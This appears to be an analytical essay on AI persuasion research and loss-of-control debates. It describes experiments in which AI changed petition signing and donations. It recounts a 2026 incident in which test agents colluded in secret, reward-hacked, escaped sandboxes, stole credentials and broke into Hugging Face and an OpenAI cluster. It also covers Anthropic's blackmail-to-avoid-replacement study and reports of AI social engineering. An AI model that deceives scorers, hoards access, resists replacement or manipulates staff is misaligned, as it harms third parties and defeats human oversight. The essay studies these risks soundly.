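People can change a survey answer without changing what they do, so testing the fear that AI will control human actions requires evidence about behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those the AI had tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

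The methods that changed people's minds were not especially good at getting them to sign the petition. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for shifting opinion but the worst for getting signatures. The researchers found no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition. It changed behaviour mostly among people who already did, so it was largely getting people to act on views they already held.

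Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give it some of a £1 bonus. Participants who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in 2025 that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act *against their own interests*. The donation result weakens this prediction, because the AI easily beat professionals at their own job, but it doesn't refute it. Most people are glad to have given pennies to a children's charity, and nobody has shown that an AI could persuade them to give up their savings as easily.

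The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, in a follow-up they had not registered in advance. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the donors got a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

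This matters a great deal for elections, because the voters a campaign persuades must stay persuaded until polling day, but much less for Hinton's scenario. An AI trying to get a password from a technician would need to convince her for only a few minutes, and she could not take the password back if she later changed her mind.

### Outside a paid study

*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) is the fullest sceptical review of what AI did in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Forecasters had warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon", and Harari had told his readers to think of the 2024 presidential race. In one incident, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press's *The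 AI Election Panic*.

The forecasts about 2024 were wrong partly because few campaigns tried what the forecasters feared. Simon and Altay cite a review, by a group close to the Democratic Party, that found most teams used AI for tasks such as drafting emails. The election is therefore better evidence of how slowly campaigns adopt technology than of how persuasive chatbots are.

Simon and Altay's stronger argument is that mass persuasion has always been difficult. An analysis of 40 field experiments on American general elections estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising at zero. In another study, researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with little effect. Voters have firm loyalties and little attention to spare. The chatbot experiments got around the lack of attention by paying people to have a political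 conversation, which few would seek out themselves.

Conversations differ from adverts, though. Brewminate quoted Altay himself as saying that the effects in the 2025 experiments were "much bigger" than those of classic campaigns. Reaching people may also be getting easier. Campaigns now reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people already choose to talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

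Simon and Altay also draw on Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who argues that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. He says people check whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the argument is good and whether the source is reliable. They also resist messages that go against their incentives or values. Anti-smoking campaigns, for example, achieve little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. A review of studies with more than 194,000 participants found that people are good at telling false news from true, and that their mistakes tend to come from doubting true news.

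The 2026 experiments are some evidence against this. Participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. These results may be compatible with the finding about headlines, because judging one headline is much easier than judging 37 claims in 14 minutes. Simon and Altay hoped that AI would be more persuasive when the facts were on its side, since a chatbot that talked people out of false conspiracy theories had not talked them out of true ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by some of the same researchers in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

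Mercier's point about interests has held up better. People in the experiments answered questions about policies that mostly had little effect on them, or about pennies they had just been given. Someone whose job or savings were at stake would have a reason to check what they were told.

### Companions and advisers

Harari worries about the intimacy that could develop over months of contact with the same AI. Simon and Altay doubt that this would give an AI much political power. Deep attachment to chatbots still seemed unusual when they wrote, and people who form such attachments generally remain aware that the companion is artificial. They also draw a comparison with marriage. There is little evidence that people change their politics to match a long-term partner's, so Simon and Altay doubt that an AI companion would have more influence.

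The comparison is weaker than it looks because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little to argue about, and because party loyalty is among the hardest things to change. Someone who asks an assistant which doctor to see may have no prior view and no friend who would contradict the answer. On moral questions, the title of a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett suggests a middle position: "People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly".

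Simon and Altay think an AI companion is more likely to flatter its user's opinions than to change them, because companies profit from companions that people keep talking to. Flattery would do little to change voters' minds, but it could make people more willing to let a companion make decisions for them.

Researchers don't yet know how much an AI's influence builds up over many conversations. The effects of a single conversation mostly disappear within months. An AI that someone consults daily could keep renewing them, or the user might grow used to it and stop listening.

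### Persuading for its own ends

In each of these experiments, people chose the position and told the AI to argue for it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI might persuade the people who audit it, but they did not test for this, and their results bear only on whether AI can persuade people, not on whether it would do so without being told.

AI persuasion may be more worrying than its average effects suggest, because an AI seeking access to a computer might need to persuade only one employee, rather than the large share of millions of voters needed to win an election. Suppose 20 people could each grant access, and the AI had a 5% chance of persuading any one of them. If their decisions were independent, it would have a 64% chance of persuading at least one. That chance would fall sharply if the first person to refuse warned the others, so staff have good reason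 to report such requests.

There is less evidence that AI systems tend to manipulate people than that they can. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports Hinton's example of a language model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being switched off, although nobody had trained it to. An AI agent has also pressured a software maintainer without being told to. But blackmail works through fear, and a system that resorts to threats may not be able to persuade people patiently.

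Observers could also easily mistake a company's purpose for the AI's own, for instance when an assistant keeps advising people to use it more. Lemoine's case shows that a person can take a chatbot's side even if the chatbot has no plan to win him over.

A better experiment would give the AI something to gain and leave out the instruction to persuade. For example, a company's staff could ask each agent for a weekly report before deciding whether to renew its access to the company's servers. The researchers would randomly assign half the agents to have an unfinished task that required continued access, and the other half to have a completed task. If the first group wrote more one-sided reports, the unfinished task would be the cause. The researchers could also forbid the agents to influence the decision and see whether the difference remained. They would need to record whether the staff renewed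 access more often for the first group, since an agent may try to persuade people and fail.

If a clear difference remained despite the prohibition, it would be strong evidence for Hinton's fear, at least in that setting. Finding no difference would be reassuring only about the models tested, and only if they had not detected the test.

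## What present systems show about future ones

Leading figures who warn of an AI takeover do not think today's systems could carry one out. Russell told AFP in September 2026 that fears for human survival do not concern current AI. According to Gulf News, he expected more danger over the next year or two from people misusing it. Hubinger likewise calls the risk from existing models low. Even Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) says below its headline that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat.

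LeCun agrees that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He said so in Seoul that October, according to the Korean news site iNews24. But the two sides disagree about what today's systems show about later ones.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks present systems reveal less about future ones than people hope. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman yet. A sceptic can fairly ask why bad behaviour by today's models should then count for more than good behaviour. Part of the answer is that a weak system may behave well only because it can't get away with misbehaving, whereas rule-breaking shows that training failed to prevent it. But engineers may correct the fault before they build anything dangerous, so bad behaviour is evidence about current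 training methods, not proof of what later ones will produce.

### Acting early or waiting

Russell wants governments to act before superhuman systems exist, because people may be unable to correct them afterwards. He proposes a licensing regime like those for aviation and medicine, but fears that governments may not adopt one until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

LeCun thinks it makes little sense to regulate or repair a machine that nobody has designed. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he compares worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920, when the first jet aircraft did not fly until 1939. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they did cars and aeroplanes, by building it, seeing what goes wrong and refining it. He concedes that mistakes along the way may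 hurt some people, but thinks they will not wipe out humanity.

The comparison is right about how engineers learn. Nobody in 1920 could have tested a jet engine's turbine blades, because no jet engine existed, and much early work on the safety of hypothetical AI may prove useless for the same reason. In 2023 Amodei, who now wants a slowdown, gave a similar reason for not wanting a pause. But trial and error made flying safe because investigators were still alive after each crash to study the wreckage. LeCun says no AI mistake will be fatal to everyone. That is the claim in dispute, and the history of aviation can't establish it.

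Some sceptics would rather focus on harms AI already causes. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He doesn't mind occasional discussion of science fiction, but thinks that letting it dominate talk about AI harms young people and technological development. Others would adapt as evidence arrives. Abbass recommends an "agile" approach to regulation, and Narayanan and Kapoor want defences that would be useful however AI turns out.

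All of them face a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of life that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma".

Whether to act now or wait for more evidence depends partly on how well late controls would work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government can require shutdown controls on AI systems now, at a cost of £1 billion, or wait two years to find out whether the systems are dangerous. There is a 5% chance that they are, and without working controls they would then do £100 billion of damage. Controls installed now would certainly work, but controls installed in two years would work only half the time, because businesses would by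 then have built everything around the systems. If the systems proved dangerous, waiting would therefore cost an average of £51 billion, made up of £50 billion in damage and £1 billion for the controls. The expected cost of waiting is 5% of that, or £2.55 billion, which is more than the cost of acting now. If late controls worked 90% of the time, the expected cost of waiting would fall to £550 million, which is less than the cost of acting now.

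Even if the government were sure of the 5%, it would therefore still need to know how much protection it loses by waiting before it could decide what to do. LeCun and Russell disagree about that at least as much as about the danger itself. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that early controls are the wrong ones, which is more likely when the evidence is thin. And it breaks down if the possible loss is human extinction, since almost any probability above zero then justifies almost any expense. Sceptics have good reason to distrust this argument, because it works equally well for any imaginable catastrophe.

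### The break-in at Hugging Face

Much of the 2026 debate focused on one event, which nobody had staged to prove a point. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated separately and published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

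In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents later involved ran on a research model the company never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

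On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. More than 50 agents joined in within hours, and about 1,200 had by 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got each answer, so they began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

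During that search, some agents got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and used them to break into the company to look for clues about the scorer. About 700 agents took part. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. They were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent found its answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

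Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI's security software raised an alert on 19 July, 11 days after the first message. The next day the company connected the activity with the break-in Hugging Face had announced and ended the tests.

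OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an earlier round of the same test, but the people on call decided they did not need to stop it, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

### What the investigators established about the cause

OpenAI identifies several causes, including the test itself. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try something forbidden.

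Training had also encouraged cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training procedure rewarded the result. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI found that reward hacking became more common during the training of the model that led the attack.

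The agents also influenced one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This text shows what information the model was using, though it is not a perfect record of why the model acted. The investigators found that agents often described the attack as outside the scope of their task, and sometimes as unethical, but nearly all carried on. Their instructions had told them to use only one specified weakness in the target software. These findings contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task".

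Wijk and colleagues had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain login details or computer access that might be useful later | 66 |
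| To help other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents collected access for later use without being told to, which is evidence for a narrow form of instrumental convergence. But the same incident counts against a strong drive for survival. Some agents agreed to end their own runs, and so fail their tasks, because the others would learn something about the scorer. One hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

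The agents tried hard to deceive the scorer but rarely reasoned about deceiving people. A few refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it thought this was manipulative. However, no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

The independent investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most for predicting what future systems will do.

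### Three readings of the same event

Russell told a conference in India in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. The Hindustan Times reported him as saying that the agents took over "a big chunk" of OpenAI's infrastructure and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. His account highlights that a leading company did not know for 11 days what its agents were doing, but it covers less of how the episode ended. The agents ran on OpenAI's machines, so the company could stop them by ending the tests once it understood what was happening. OpenAI also reports that they controlled one research cluster, so "a big chunk" sounds like an exaggeration.

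Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents reliably, which is enough to meet the UN panel's definition. The case does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, which also requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

LeCun had "zero concerns" about the incident. Constantin reports that he called it "totally preventable" and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". OpenAI's own figures support his view that it was preventable. The company had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, but was not running it on these tests. It believes the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In later trials, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems when OpenAI gave them the same instructions and surrounding software as the customer version of ChatGPT.

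His other claim, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", is wrong about their instructions but closer to the truth about what training had rewarded. The sandbox did fail, but OpenAI had tested it, and the agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A better sandbox would have held these agents, but a more capable model might find flaws in that one too. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

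Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, blames the models' training. In The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*, she argues that people set the wrong boundaries and rewards, and that the models had learned to win by any route that worked, and did so. She calls this "specification failure". Her account explains the cheating very well, and OpenAI's example of the copied software fits her description almost exactly.

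It explains the cooperation less well. OpenAI had not set out to reward agents for organising in secret or for sacrificing their own results. The company believes the agents carried over a habit from other training, in which it had allowed agents to work together. Ghosh's diagnosis is also less reassuring than it sounds, because specifying what people want is the problem Wiener raised in 1960 and Russell has written about for years. Russell says the agents broke in because OpenAI had asked them to do well in an exam. Ghosh would accept a planned pause if people used it to become better at building AI safely.

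The three readings can all be partly right. The training rewarded cheating, the sandbox failed to contain the agents, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether developers will correct such faults faster than models become able to exploit them. OpenAI has since begun rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. The company called the incident both "an outlier scenario" and a "warning shot". One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning people get.

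### Other incidents of 2026

METR had already documented dozens of cases other than the July break-in across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic disclosed four between July and September, according to the Hindustan Times. In each, staff had mistakenly connected a model under test to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's, then downloaded user data and deleted records. LeCun's explanation fits this case better than it fits OpenAI's, because the model may have had little reason to think the target was real. Another Anthropic model broke into unrelated accounts and then withdrew.

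In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried social engineering, or tricking people into giving help or access. The Hindustan Times reported 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This bears on whether AI would manipulate people without being told to. But 19 actions could be a high rate or a tiny one, depending on how many tests the institute ran, and the two companies can't be meaningfully compared without that number.

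The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The rise is weak evidence that AI systems were becoming less obedient, because more people were using agents by then and the news from OpenAI had probably made them more willing to report odd behaviour.

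A smaller case, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, is harder to blame on a flawed sandbox. An agent wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was training meant to protect models against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document to hijack the AI reading it. If it is right, an attempt to make the model safer produced a new fault, which is a reason to doubt that safety fixes will accumulate without creating new problems.

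### Blackmail in the laboratory

Incidents show what can happen but rarely why, because nobody can rerun them with one thing changed, as researchers can with experiments. The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the source of the blackmail example that Hinton often cites.

Anthropic's researchers tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, a model managed a fictional firm's email and had a goal such as promoting American interests. It learned from the messages that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

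Under the most provocative instructions, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 attempts, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Blackmail almost disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, so those pressures caused it. Direct orders not to use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

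The experiment shows that models from several companies can respond to such pressure with deliberate harm, even though their developers had trained them not to. The percentages do not estimate how often an AI would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office, because the researchers had left the model few other ways to keep its position and had put the affair in a short set of emails, where it seemed likely to matter. Anthropic admitted both weaknesses and knew of no similar case in real use.

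When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real, it chose blackmail 55.1% of the time after concluding that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time after concluding that it was a test. If the model's stated conclusions reflect what drives its behaviour, tests may make models look safer than they are. But the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about its reasoning in those attempts may have produced both the conclusion and the blackmail.

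*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, is the most thorough criticism of such research. It compares the study of "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who wanted to believe that apes could talk collected striking anecdotes and read human meaning into them. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of its signs followed prompts from its teachers.

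Summerfield and colleagues see the same mistakes in work on AI. They say researchers report a few alarming transcripts, often without a control condition or a clear theory of what scheming would be, and describe the results with words such as "pretend" that imply the system has a mind. They ask for better experiments, without claiming that the danger is imaginary.

Their complaint about anecdotes and missing controls applies only partly to *Agentic Misalignment*, which reported rates and varied the pressures. The concern about prompting applies much more strongly, because the researchers wrote the whole situation and the model may have been continuing their story. A better test would give the model several easy, harmless ways to object to its replacement and check whether it used them.

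The July incident makes this criticism less reassuring, since nobody scripted a scenario in which OpenAI's agents would attack another company. It also supports part of the criticism, because the agents spent most of their effort on a misunderstanding about how OpenAI would score them, which is very different from plotting for power. A person who read only their most dramatic messages could easily miss that.

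### Two international assessments

In February, five months before the break-in, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI was not capable enough to escape control. But they saw early signs of the necessary abilities, and found that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would have enough of them. They also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use. Developers could therefore overlook a dangerous ability before release.

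By September the UN panel had a real case to assess, and its first report to the General Assembly found that the case combined the main risk factors. The two assessments are compatible. The agents had the ability to break into a well-defended company, a tendency to use it, and an opportunity that OpenAI had left open. But there is no evidence that they could have kept going once people tried to stop them.

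Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, says safeguards must cover "both the AI itself and the system around it", according to the Hindustan Times. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly recommend safeguards in the surrounding system, while researchers such as Hubinger work mostly on the AI itself. The events of July give little support for relying on only one of these.

### Where two groups of forecasters parted

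The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to find out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) whether any evidence could bring the two sides together. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger and had them work through each other's arguments, a method known as adversarial collaboration. The concerned group were all specialists in AI or related risks, while most of the sceptical group were superforecasters, like those in Karger's 2022 study.

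| Median estimate | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.1% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI surpasses humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

At the end, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics', and many participants did not attribute the small changes in their estimates to the arguments they had heard. The groups hardly differed on whether very powerful AI would arrive this century. That makes them unlike LeCun and Jordan, who doubt that today's methods will lead to such AI or that the idea of superintelligence makes sense.

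The participants also searched for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a report by independent testers that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether testers would report this by 2030 would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. If the groups had disagreed mainly about the next few years, that figure should have been much larger.

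The two groups disagreed mostly about the decades after that. The sceptics expected change to be slow enough for people to adapt, and thought that a claim as extraordinary as human extinction needed strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous by default, and that those who called it safe should have to prove it. Their estimates for the next thousand years nearly converged, but the question counted several outcomes short of extinction.

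The study had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general would respond. The participants also finished before any AI agents had broken into a company on their own. Both sides should still accept some future observations as evidence, and those would be more informative than another estimate.

| Observation | Who should change their mind |
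|---|---|
| Agents keep breaking out after developers have repaired the sandboxes, removed impossible tasks and monitored every run | Sceptics who blame poor engineering |
| An AI system keeps running for weeks while its operators are trying to stop it | Sceptics who expect people to stay in charge |
| Serious misbehaviour becomes much rarer over several generations of more capable models | Those who expect alignment to fall behind capability |
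| AI does most AI research for several years, and people still find and correct its faults | Those who expect an intelligence explosion to end human control |

Test results alone could not show that misbehaviour had become rarer, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Researchers would also need records of what agents do in ordinary use, and AI companies currently hold most of those records.
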